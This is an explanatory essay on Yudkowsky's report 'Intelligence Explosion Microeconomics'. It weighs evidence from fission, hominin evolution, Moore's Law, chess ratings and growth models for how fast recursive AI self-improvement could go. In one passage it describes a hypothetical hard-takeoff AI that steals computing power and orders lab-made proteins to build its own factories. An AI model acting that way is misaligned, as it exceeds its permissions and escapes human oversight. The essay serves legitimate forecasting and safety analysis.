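# Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" and the returns on cognitive reinvestment

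## What does the report ask, and how does it propose to answer?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still, until they far surpass human intelligence. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asks how fast this process would go and what existing evidence bears on the answer. The work is a 93-page technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky argues that the explosion would be very fast, but he presents the formal question as open, and a reader can take it up without accepting his answer.

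### From Good's argument to an open problem

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, but that doesn't necessarily follow. A machine might be better at design than its makers and still produce only a slightly better successor, whose own successor improves by even less.

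The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also showed how it could fail. A 10% gain in one generation might yield only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains kept halving forever, intelligence would level off about 21% above that of the first ancestor. Chalmers cautioned that an argument that succeeds on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, he answered 26 commentaries and expressed mild disappointment that none of them had focused on the thesis. He thought the prospects for a full explosion might depend largely on it.

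Modelers had left the same gap. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, surveyed the mathematical work on runaway growth and found a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur." He did find many related models. In one, from 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff assumed that money buys machine researchers, that more researchers make computing cheaper, and that cheaper computing buys still more researchers. If spending at the outset adds the equivalent of the whole human research community each year, and computing power per dollar at first doubles every four years, the model's research community grows to infinity in under five years. Solomonoff's equations track the size of that community and the price of computing, but they have no term for a mind that gets better at design and uses the gain to design a better mind.

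Yudkowsky set out to fill this gap, or at least to define it. MIRI's April 2013 notice, *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released*, listed the subject among the open problems in the institute's research program. In his own announcement, Yudkowsky described the work as a more compact and, he hoped, more coherent successor to the "AI Foom Debate," and he invited economists to take the problem further. He had conducted that debate with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. They used "foom" to mean a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too fast for people and institutions to respond while it happens. The collected debate includes the 2013 report as its final chapter.

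### What gets reinvested

Cognitive reinvestment, the paper's central term, means using the output of thinking to get larger, faster or better-designed minds, which then think more. The returns are the further cognitive ability that each round yields. Yudkowsky counts an AI as reinvesting whether it rewrites its own code, writes a successor, earns money for server time or builds a better chip factory. He deliberately keeps the definition of intelligence loose. He prefers "efficient cross-domain optimization," roughly the ability to reach hard goals of many kinds without wasting computation, but he does not want the question to depend on that definition, just as someone can point at burning sticks and ask why fire is hot without already having a theory of combustion.

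An explosion in this sense differs from a general economic speed-up. Hanson had already modeled an economy in which firms can turn computers into skilled labor by running software copies of scanned human brains, known as ems. He found that the world economy would double in a matter of months, but every worker in the model is an em no smarter than the person scanned.

Yudkowsky also sets aside two objections for separate treatment: that governments might monitor AI projects and stop an explosion, and that an AI might prefer to improve slowly. He wants to know how fast an agent could improve if it tried and nothing new stood in its way. Otherwise, he complains, people argue that a possible explosion is harmless because monitors will catch it, and that failed monitoring is harmless because no explosion is possible, without fully examining either claim. The "microeconomics" of the title reflects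 the same interest in agents, which look for the best return and work around obstacles, whereas uranium bricks in a reactor do not push a control rod back out.

### Fermi's pile and the number k

The report takes its key quantity, the neutron multiplication factor k, from the first human-made self-sustaining fission reaction. Enrico Fermi's team started the reaction on December 2, 1942, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces through this process. The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

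Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then settled. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, after fourteen doublings, or growth of about 16,000-fold.

That pile had a k of 1.0006. Most neutrons leave a splitting atom at once, and physicists call them prompt. About 0.6% are delayed because they come from the later breakdown of fission products. Prompt neutrons alone gave a k of 0.9946, so the chain reaction needed the delayed ones to keep going. At a k of 1.0006, the reaction rate doubles in roughly 1,155 generations of neutrons, and the delayed neutrons slowed those generations enough that each doubling took two minutes. If prompt neutrons alone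 had supplied the same k, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

In AI, the delay is the time before a gain can be used to produce further gains. A new chip factory takes years to build, while better code brings gains as soon as it runs, and rented servers do so nearly as soon. To show how much the delay matters, Yudkowsky notes that an investment that returns 100-fold in a year is far worse than one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour, provided the investor can keep reinvesting. Compounded hourly, the second returns more than 6,000-fold over the year.

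Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy. He notes that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that the pile is only a simple process. The k he borrows is also much vaguer than the original, because nobody can count units of improvement. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate that the pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers, but nobody understands the space of possible cognitive algorithms that well. Yudkowsky therefore asks only roughly where k would fall.

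### Fizzle, combustion, explosion

He sketches three possibilities, with a warning that they are points on a spectrum that compresses several independent variables.

In the "intelligence fizzle," k is below 1. The argument is that most problems have exponentially many candidate solutions and searchers soon use up the easy ones, so each equal step in performance takes a multiple of the work the last one took. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gets back log(w). If it reinvests that, it has log(w + log(w)), and so on. With natural logarithms and w = 1,000, the successive values are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. The first reinvestment raises the return by about 0.1%, and the second by about 0.0001%. In the accompanying story, engineers build machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and they cost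 more than they are worth.

The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes a logarithm from the start, and the dispute is over whether AI research follows one. Yudkowsky knew of no one who had defended the fizzle at length. The philosopher David Thorstad has since come closer than most, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing without replacement from a pond, where the easy fish are caught first, and he holds that predicting sustained acceleration requires unusually strong evidence.

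The "intelligence combustion" position is that k is slightly above 1. The world economy is full of intelligent agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and for many decades it has grown roughly exponentially without collapsing or exploding. On this view, there is no reason to expect a different pattern when the intelligence runs on silicon instead of carbon. Any single AI would be small beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so most progress in AI would come from the economy at large. Growth would speed up gradually as machine labor got cheaper, perhaps until the economy's doubling time was between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

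Yudkowsky defends the "intelligence explosion" proper, which needs a prompt k well above 1. He argues first that human evolution shows no sign of needing exponentially more effort for each gain in intelligence. Second, people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science and computers to give themselves bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could make such improvements to itself, so its growth curve should lie well above the human one. In his scenario, an AI rewrites its software and buys or steals computing power. By the time those quick gains run out, it can design proteins, order them from laboratories by email and build its own molecular factories. The growth argument does not depend on this last step, which needs a separate case about what intelligence can do in the physical world.

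### The outside view against the Lucas critique

The defenders of combustion and of explosion disagree about which part of the same history to extrapolate. Hanson takes what psychologists call the outside view, forecasting a case from the record of similar past cases and ignoring its particular details. Experiments support this method. People who predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping are less accurate than people who simply recall when they finished last year, and picturing the details makes the forecast even less accurate.

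Hanson treats sudden jumps in the growth rate of the world's total capacity as the similar cases. Sandberg reports Hanson's estimates of the economy's doubling time as 224,000 years in the hunting era, 909 years under farming and 6.3 years under industry. The two jumps sped growth up by factors of about 246 and 144. Another jump by either factor would bring the doubling time down to between nine and sixteen days, which fits the week to a month that Hanson forecast in a 2008 blog post. Hanson does expect large change, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he expected a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

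Yudkowsky answers with an argument from macroeconomics. According to the Phillips curve, unemployment falls when inflation rises. Economists had observed this pattern while the Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the Fed stopped doing so in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a trend observed under one policy may fail under another, so economists should model the preferences and constraints that produce it, which are called its microfoundations. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to growth. Every historical trend, including Moore's Law, comes from a period when human brains kept the same basic design, and he sees no reason for those trends to hold once the researchers can improve their own minds.

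He also complains that people who use the outside view get different answers because they compare AI to different things. Hanson groups it with farming and industry, the futurist Ray Kurzweil groups it with Moore's Law, and one online commenter grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. The method works for Christmas shopping because this year's resembles last year's. Yudkowsky thinks it should work less well when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other.

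Hanson, in *Foom Debate, Again*, denies that he has one true analogy. He takes a "useful if weak" starting estimate from past jumps in growth. Dozens of factors in growth have come and gone over a few million years, but the overall growth rate has jumped and stayed up only three times. He therefore thinks a new factor is unlikely to cause another such jump, unless there is reason, from well-tested ideas about growth, to think it special. He looks for those ideas in the economics of growth. He had argued in 2008 that new abstractions are easy to invent, and that people should test them on familiar subjects, where they can check the results, before relying on them for a distant future.

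That advice is sound as far as it goes, but familiar ground contains no case of a mind redesigning itself, so an abstraction built for that case can't be fully tested there. Hanson's preferred concepts have passed their tests, but only in economies run by unaltered human brains. The Lucas critique also doesn't favor fast growth as such, because deeper causes can slow growth as easily as speed it up. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that fitted a hyperbola to world population and had it reach infinity in 2026, whereas the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

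Yudkowsky concedes to Hanson that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that curves nobody can observe directly leave much room for error. He claims only vague qualitative predictions for his own model, but he does not accept that the outside view should be preferred by default.

### Three steps toward a formal model

Yudkowsky proposes that both sides write down their assumptions. The first step is to turn each stance separately into growth curves, which are functions from cumulative investment to output, precise enough that anyone can calculate what follows. The holder of the stance then states which curves past observations rule out and how smooth the remaining ones should be. For instance, someone who believes that each equal gain in intelligence requires an exponentially larger brain would have to reconcile that curve with the sizes of human and chimpanzee brains.

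The second step puts the separate models into a common format, with a large table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which observations count against them, but doesn't judge between the models. Researchers would do that in the third step. They would assemble a range of possible curves wide enough to include one close to the truth, give more initial weight to the simple and regular ones, and use Bayes's rule to update those weights on the historical record. They would then derive probabilities and vary the assumptions to see which answers still hold. Yudkowsky judged the whole project to be the size of a doctoral thesis or larger, and easy to get wrong.

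Yudkowsky expected even a successful third step to yield only a handful of yes-or-no answers. He thought one of them would be yes to a hard takeoff, because he believed history already rules out most of the regular curves that would prevent it. But early attempts at modeling led him to think the most likely result was "Dunno." He hoped to learn whether AI would still be improving quickly when it reached roughly human level, since that decides whether the world has time to react, and whether early growth would be smooth or jerky. He did not expect to learn when advanced AI would arrive, arguing that this depends on too many unknown quantities for anyone to name even the decade. His own median estimate was forty-five years earlier than that of Carl Shulman, a fellow researcher who had contributed to the 2008 debate.

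## What does human evolution show about the returns on intelligence?

Yudkowsky's main evidence that k could be well above 1 comes from human ancestry. Natural selection has no foresight and keeps random changes that happen to help, yet it turned an ape's intelligence into a human's in a few million years. He argues that if such a crude process kept getting good returns, researchers who can improve their own minds should do far better. But the returns on intelligence are hard to establish because they have to be inferred from surviving skulls and tools.

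### Why larger brains count as evidence

The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Yudkowsky treats the body's energy as a budget. If a unit of energy did more for reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, animals that moved energy from the brain to the immune system would leave more descendants. The shift would continue until an extra unit helped reproduction equally in either place, which economists call equal marginal returns.

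If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy, an animal that already outwits every deer it hunts would gain nothing from outwitting them by more, so its descendants should end up with smaller brains. The same should happen if one part of the brain is a bottleneck. Yudkowsky illustrates this with meals made of one hot dog and one bun. Each bun takes one unit of labor. The first hot dog also takes one unit, and each additional hot dog takes one unit more than the last. Nine meals therefore take 54 units. Ten hot dogs alone take 55, so someone with 54 units of labor could not make a tenth meal even if buns were free.

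Brains grew larger as hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) evolved. Yudkowsky infers that better wiring made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that neither extra neurons nor extra thinking brought sharply falling returns. Economists call this pattern, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total use of it, the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on light in total.

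This evidence indicates the direction of the returns but not their size. Yudkowsky puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a 2024 review, gives skull capacities of 450 cubic centimeters for *Australopithecus*, about the same as for great apes, and 1,350 to 1,500 for modern humans and Neanderthals, which suggests a factor closer to three. Either figure counts against the claim that each equal step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. But brains became better wired as they grew, so we can't tell how much size alone contributed. The evidence also reflects returns in offspring, and better thinking doesn't always lead to more children, as with John von Neumann, who had one.

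The same test gives a less favorable result for recent history. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) reports that late Neanderthals had brains of 1,600 to 1,700 cubic centimeters and that human brains have shrunk within the last ten thousand years. Yudkowsky allows that the returns may have leveled off lately and that a smaller brain can be more efficient. But those ten thousand years include farming, writing and science, so the fastest growth in human power did not come from larger brains.

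### Cheaper food, rivals and by-products

Brains could also have grown because more energy became available. Cooking, for example, lets a body use less energy on digestion, so a species could support a bigger brain without any improvement in wiring. That possibility weakens Yudkowsky's inference about algorithms, but a general surplus should enlarge other organs too. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that hominin brains grew from about twice to more than five times the size expected for the body, so something made brains a better use of energy than other organs.

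Social competition is a more serious rival explanation. If a slightly cleverer animal wins the mate or the status, small differences in ability bring large rewards, and a whole species can evolve brains that use a lot of energy without becoming much better at anything except competing with each other. An AI that predicts how proteins fold gets no such reward for being slightly better.

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, put these explanations into a mathematical model. Simulated females divide their energy among brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. They use the skills their brains acquire to get more energy, either alone, with a partner or against rivals. Competition between individuals set off arms races in brain size, but the brains needed too much energy to stabilize at human size. Cooperation made brains smaller,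 because individuals could rely on a partner's skills. Human-sized brains evolved when most challenges came from the environment and learning had only weakly diminishing returns, meaning that even a skilled individual still gained a lot from learning more.

The need for sustained returns on learning favors Yudkowsky, but another result from the model counts against his budget argument. In the model, selection acts on the number of egg follicles close to ovulation, which sets fertility, and never directly on brain size. Brains grow because development links the two traits. If that is what happened, brain size never settled where marginal returns were equal, and the budget argument fails as Yudkowsky states it. González-Forero also suspects that the sustained returns on learning came from culture, since people can keep learning from what others have accumulated. The model has 26 parameters,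 some fitted by hand, and predicts unrealistic paths for *Homo habilis* and *Homo ergaster*. It still shows that brains could have grown as a by-product, which makes the budget argument less secure.

### Five million years of selection

Yudkowsky's second argument compares the time between stages of human evolution. He counts 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had required ten times as much selection as the one before, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. He acknowledges that these stages are names people gave to fossils, and that nobody has shown that equal amounts of cognitive improvement lie between them. The dates are also uncertain. González-Forero starts the brain expansion four million years ago, and the 2024 review puts *Homo erectus* at about two million, which would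 make the intervals roughly equal.

His reply is that brain size, tools, campfires and throat shapes all seem to have changed at a steady or moderately increasing rate. Later work supports him on brain size. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analyzed 285 skulls. They repeated each analysis on 1,000 versions of the data to allow for uncertain dates and family trees. They found that brains grew gradually within species, relative to body size, and that this growth was faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals.

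Püschel and colleagues' finding contradicts an older view held by Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge. As *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) recounts, they held that brain size stayed much the same within each hominin species and that the average rose because larger-brained species survived. The pace of the increase remains in question. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) describes a steep upturn in relative brain size when *Homo* appeared about 2.5 million years ago. Before that, australopithecines had brains of the usual size for primates of their body size. Neither a steady acceleration nor an upturn looks like a process in which further gains were getting harder.

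But brain volume is a poor proxy for intelligence. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimeters. There is even less evidence on other relevant traits, and *Through Time and Across Traits* notes that cooperation has no accepted measure.

Yudkowsky would also expect other species to have nearly caught up with humans if returns had fallen sharply, much as millions of species are poisonous and none has taken over the "poison niche." The Neanderthals weaken this evidence, because they were near-equals with brains as large as ours and survived until about 40,000 years ago. But they inherited most of their abilities from ancestors they shared with us, and no separate line, such as the chimpanzees', came close.

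### The arithmetic of a useful mutation

Time is only a rough measure of how much selection took place. Once hominins competed mainly with their brains, selection on brains probably intensified, perhaps enormously. A steady rise over time could then be consistent with falling returns, if each gain required more selection than the last. Yudkowsky uses population genetics to limit this possibility.

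Suppose a mutation gives its bearers an average fitness of 1 + s, where everyone else has a fitness of 1. Its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2s, because most new mutations disappear by chance while they are still rare. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. For a 3% advantage and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 2 × 13.12 / 0.03, or about 875 generations. The table also covers two smaller advantages and converts generations to years at 23 years each, the figure González-Forero and Gómez-Robles use.

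| Fitness advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations to spread | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 20,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 200,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2 million |

Many mutations can spread at once, but some help only after another has become common, so these have to spread in sequence. At 20,000 years each, about 250 of them could spread in five million years. Yudkowsky thinks this explains why the human brain still looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, no matter how strong the selection on it was.

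If the advantage per mutation had shrunk a hundredfold during human evolution, evolution would nearly have stopped. Yudkowsky concludes that returns on single mutations cannot have fallen very far. If selection was intense, the better inference is that cognition improved a great deal and that people are much smarter than chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky names mate choice as one loophole in this argument. If hominins preferred whichever mate seemed even slightly cleverer, a tiny cognitive gain could carry a large fitness advantage, and the formulas would measure only the fitness advantage. The failed arms races in González-Forero's model are some evidence against rivalry as the cause of human brain size, but the model includes only females that reproduce by cloning, so it can't test mate choice. The formulas also give a minimum fitness advantage for the mutations that spread, but they don't measure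 how rare such mutations became. If they became rarer, progress should have slowed over time even if each one still brought a large benefit, unless larger populations supplied more mutations. The skulls show no slowing before the last ten thousand years or so, which is reassuring for Yudkowsky's argument as far as brain size goes.

### Gains that come only once

Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but no person could have done it alone. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees, and they pass on what they learn. The more of this gap in achievement is due to these two facts, the less is due to better brains. A species can also gain from acquiring language only once. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) says the mental differences between individual humans and chimpanzees consist of language, social learning and cooperation, and notes that chimpanzees have better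 working memory.

Yudkowsky sets out this rival account at length. He first replies that chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly between brains would probably never understand linear algebra. Language needed a capable brain. He also suspects that people have barely crossed the threshold. AIs could copy themselves and pass complete skills to each other, like thousands of Einsteins who could read each other's minds.

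But the first small ability to pool knowledge may have been worth more than all later improvements to it. A thousand individuals who share 1% of what they know might outperform a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share everything might do worse than a hundred million who share 1%. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the printing press, which only improved on existing ways of sharing knowledge, yet the gains that followed seem to have exceeded those from speech or writing.

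Work on cultural evolution gives Yudkowsky some support. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, cites research by Lewis and Laland on how accurately individuals copy skills from one another. If each copy succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of copies lasts about ten steps. At 95% it lasts about twenty, and at 99% about a hundred. The benefit of better copying therefore keeps rising as copying approaches perfection, and software can be copied exactly. A longer chain preserves knowledge but doesn't guarantee that anyone adds to it, so the effect on invention could be smaller.

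Another supposed threshold is generality. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there is nothing further to gain. Yudkowsky finds this much less plausible, since some people never manage to learn linear algebra. With endless time and paper, they could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand, but they still wouldn't understand what the simulated von Neumann understood.

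Yudkowsky is willing to believe that hominins crossed real thresholds, but he is "extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds are already in our past." His skepticism seems right, since people can't yet add hardware to their brains or rewrite their own mental algorithms. That is a reason to expect more thresholds, but it doesn't measure them. If culture accounts for most of the gap between people and chimpanzees, the gap is weak evidence of how much a better brain adds.

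### What selection was rewarding

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, thinks the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans reflects what selection happened to favor. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that chimpanzees faced little selection for making tools, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unmade for millions of years. When conditions changed and selection began to favor these abilities, progress looked sudden. AI developers try to make their systems useful all along, so they should find such changes early, and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

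Ngo examined Christiano's argument and was unsure of it. He put a 45% probability on the explanation it depends on, that selection did not directly favor cultural skills in other animals. He put 40% on such skills being of little use without better general abilities, and 15% on their being too complex for other animals to acquire. He also doubted that developers would find every simple improvement. For example, AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early version in *Perceptrons*. Developers also now leave most of the design to automatic training, which can reward the wrong thing much as evolution did.

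Christiano's point weakens one use of the evidence, because a large gain from a long-neglected change doesn't show that the next gain will come as easily. But a modest set of changes to an ape's brain still produced an animal that could learn nuclear physics, so such designs exist whether or not evolution was selecting for them.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope (2023) goes further and argues that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies. At two updates a second over 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates per generation, while natural selection makes one. If culture saved even a ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genes change. Pope argues that humans advanced beyond other species when they began to pass on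 what they learned. In his view, AI developers can't make a comparable gain by saving wasted learning, because they already use most of their computing power to train single large models.

Pope explains persuasively why the human jump was abrupt, though he overstates the barrier to passing on learning, since many young animals learn by imitating their parents. But his conclusion is too strong. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that his standard would rule out most arguments from similar cases. Pope also overlooks much of Yudkowsky's reason for citing evolution, which is to put a limit on how fast intelligence could get harder to improve. And Pope agrees that a fast takeoff could happen if AIs contribute to AI research, which is the feedback Yudkowsky has in mind.

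### Hard steps

All of this evidence comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, because planets where it didn't have no one to study their history. Smithsonian magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets* describes the physicist Brandon Carter's argument that intelligent life normally takes longer to evolve than its star lasts, which would make Earth exceptionally lucky. If this "hard steps" model is right, the human record could make intelligence look far easier to evolve than it is.

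Yudkowsky explains the effect with an example about lockpickers. Many people each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes ten hours or more on average. A few succeed by luck. Those few spend the same time on average on a ten-hour lock as on a hundred-hour lock, because anyone who got stuck on either one didn't finish. Hard steps in evolution should likewise be spread fairly evenly over a planet's history. The origin of life or of multicellular organisms could be one. The last few million years are too short a period to be likely to contain a hard step, and the fifty million or so years that separate humans from mouse-like ancestors are probably too short as well.

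Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps, because the transitions leading to humans may not have been improbable in the time available. If so, we don't need to correct for luck when interpreting the evolutionary record. Even if Carter was right that there were hard steps, they probably happened long before there were apes, so the argument about hominins changes little.

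### From natural selection to engineers

To apply this to AI, Yudkowsky needs a link between what is hard for evolution and what is hard for engineers. He proposes that engineers should find each stage easier, because they can imagine a whole design and work backward from a goal, while evolution needs every intermediate form to be advantageous. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are efficient, but evolution has produced them only a handful of times. He asks readers to imagine car engines if every 2% improvement since the Model T had needed a thousand generations to spread and had only a 4% chance of doing so.

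Engineers could progress faster than evolution did and still find the last stretch relatively harder. They might, for example, take eighty years to match *Homo erectus* and another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky says this would astonish him, because the two species share nearly all their brain structures and the final stretch took evolution relatively little time. He grants that it could happen if engineers reached the first level by a method that didn't extend to the second. That exception has become more important because AI has not followed evolution's route. Language models learn from human writing, and they could produce working code without first matching a mouse's ability to find its way around. The hominin record can't rule out a difficult stretch on a different route, though it gives no reason to expect one just above the human level.

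Natural selection did not involve reinvestment, in which intelligence is used to increase intelligence. Let W be the total improvement work done so far, and suppose intelligence grows as W^p. Under natural selection, the work comes from outside at a fairly steady rate. In a self-improving AI, intelligence does the work, so W grows at a rate of cW^p, where c is the amount of useful work done per unit of intelligence per unit of time. If p is below 1, proportional growth slows down. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, W reaches infinity in a finite time according to the equation, so in practice growth accelerates until something outside the equation stops it.

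Yudkowsky takes the hominin record to show a p of about 1 or somewhat more. That estimate applies to AI only if the record reflects gains from better thinking, not just success in winning mates or a one-time boost from culture, and if the AI's gains include getting better at designing AI. Even then, the speed depends on c. There is good reason to expect a high c, since better code can go to every copy of an AI at once, while a useful gene takes 20,000 years to spread. But an AI also has to find the better code, and the fossil record can't show how many experiments that takes or how long each one runs.

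## What do Moore's Law, chess and later measurements show?

Computing is better documented than human evolution. Engineers have tracked chip speeds for decades, chess programs have ratings, and economists now use similar data to estimate whether advances in AI could drive further advances.

### Moore's Law with faster researchers

In 2001 Yudkowsky asked Ray Kurzweil about a graph of Moore's Law, the trend by which computing speeds double about every eighteen months. The graph showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same trend. Yudkowsky wanted to know why the pace would stay the same once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was what would keep the trend going. He also seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might rise at the same rate as their designers'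 ability. Yudkowsky notes that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his mind since.

That answer requires a coincidence, because human engineers kept the doublings coming while thinking no faster than they did in 1970. For the trend to hold its pace after machines take over from them, chips would have to become much harder to improve at just that moment. Yudkowsky tests the idea with an extreme case. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and he argues that physics would allow thinking a million times faster. At that speed, the years from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing would pass in about 21 hours. It's hard to believe that engineers thinking that fast would still need eighteen months to design the next chip, unless something other than thinking held them up.

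The "folded-in" version of Moore's Law puts the researchers on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third 4.5, and so on. The total approaches 36 months, when speed becomes infinite. If the researchers benefit from each small gain at once, without waiting for a full doubling, their speed S follows

dS/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × S²

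with time in months. One factor of S is there because chips improve in proportion to their current speed, and the other because the researchers work S times as fast. Starting from S = 1, speed becomes infinite at 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

Machine speed can become infinite in a finite time even if it grows more slowly than exponentially from one generation to the next. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with this result. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on of the original time, which add up to only about 1.6 times the first. If it is just n times as fast, the times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. No real chip will become infinitely fast, but Ord points out that such a curve can still describe most of the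 growth before some limit stops it.

Yudkowsky offers the folded-in version of Moore's Law only as an illustration. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's Law to play much of a role in an intelligence explosion, because chip factories bring returns only after a delay. He also expects better algorithms to matter more than speed, and notes that the dominant species on Earth does not have the fastest neurons.

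Slow experiments could also hold back fast thinkers. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. Yudkowsky replies that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they lack researchers' thinking time rather than equipment. He concedes that building new instruments might slow an AI down, much as delayed neutrons slowed the reaction in Fermi's pile.

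### What the chess ratings can bear

Chess gives a rough way to separate the effects of hardware and software. If the program stays the same, exponential growth in computing power produces a steady rise in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. This looks like evidence for the intelligence fizzle, in which each equal gain takes a multiple of the resources needed for the last.

But an Elo rating, as Ord explains, is the logarithm of a strength score that gives the odds of one player beating another, and every 400 points multiply those odds by ten. The same chess programs therefore improve linearly when measured in rating points and exponentially in odds. The steady rise in ratings doesn't show whether returns on computing power are diminishing, because the answer depends on the scale.

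Yudkowsky's own example concerns chess software. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second. Deep Rybka 3, a later program running on an ordinary desktop processor, reached a rating of 3,202 with 2.4 billion operations per second, about a fifth as many. A 500-point lead means odds of roughly 18 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated player.

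The comparison shows that better programming can more than make up for a large loss of computing power, but it is too crude to show by how much. The two ratings come from different sets of opponents, and a count of floating-point operations leaves out the custom chess chips that did most of Deep Blue's searching. The comparison also doesn't measure the programmers' work, so it can't show whether each gain took more effort than the one before. And chess has no reinvestment to observe, because a better chess program doesn't help anyone write the next one.

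### Putting a number on the returns

Yudkowsky wanted a model of how chess programs improve with computing power and with the total time that engineers spend on them. Economists already had a suitable equation. In a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995, technology A improves at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = A^(−β) × I^λ

where I is research effort. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises, which is the effect Thorstad describes with his pond of ever fewer easy fish. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.

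Now suppose A is the ability of AI software and the AI does the research, so that effort rises in step with ability. Replacing I with A gives a growth rate of A^(λ−β), which accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1. If β is set to 1 for simplicity and λ is 1.2, each doubling of A takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings take less than eight times as long as the first. If λ is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and the eleventh takes four times as long as the first.

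Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out an explosion. Thorstad is right that β is above zero, but growth slows only if β also exceeds λ.

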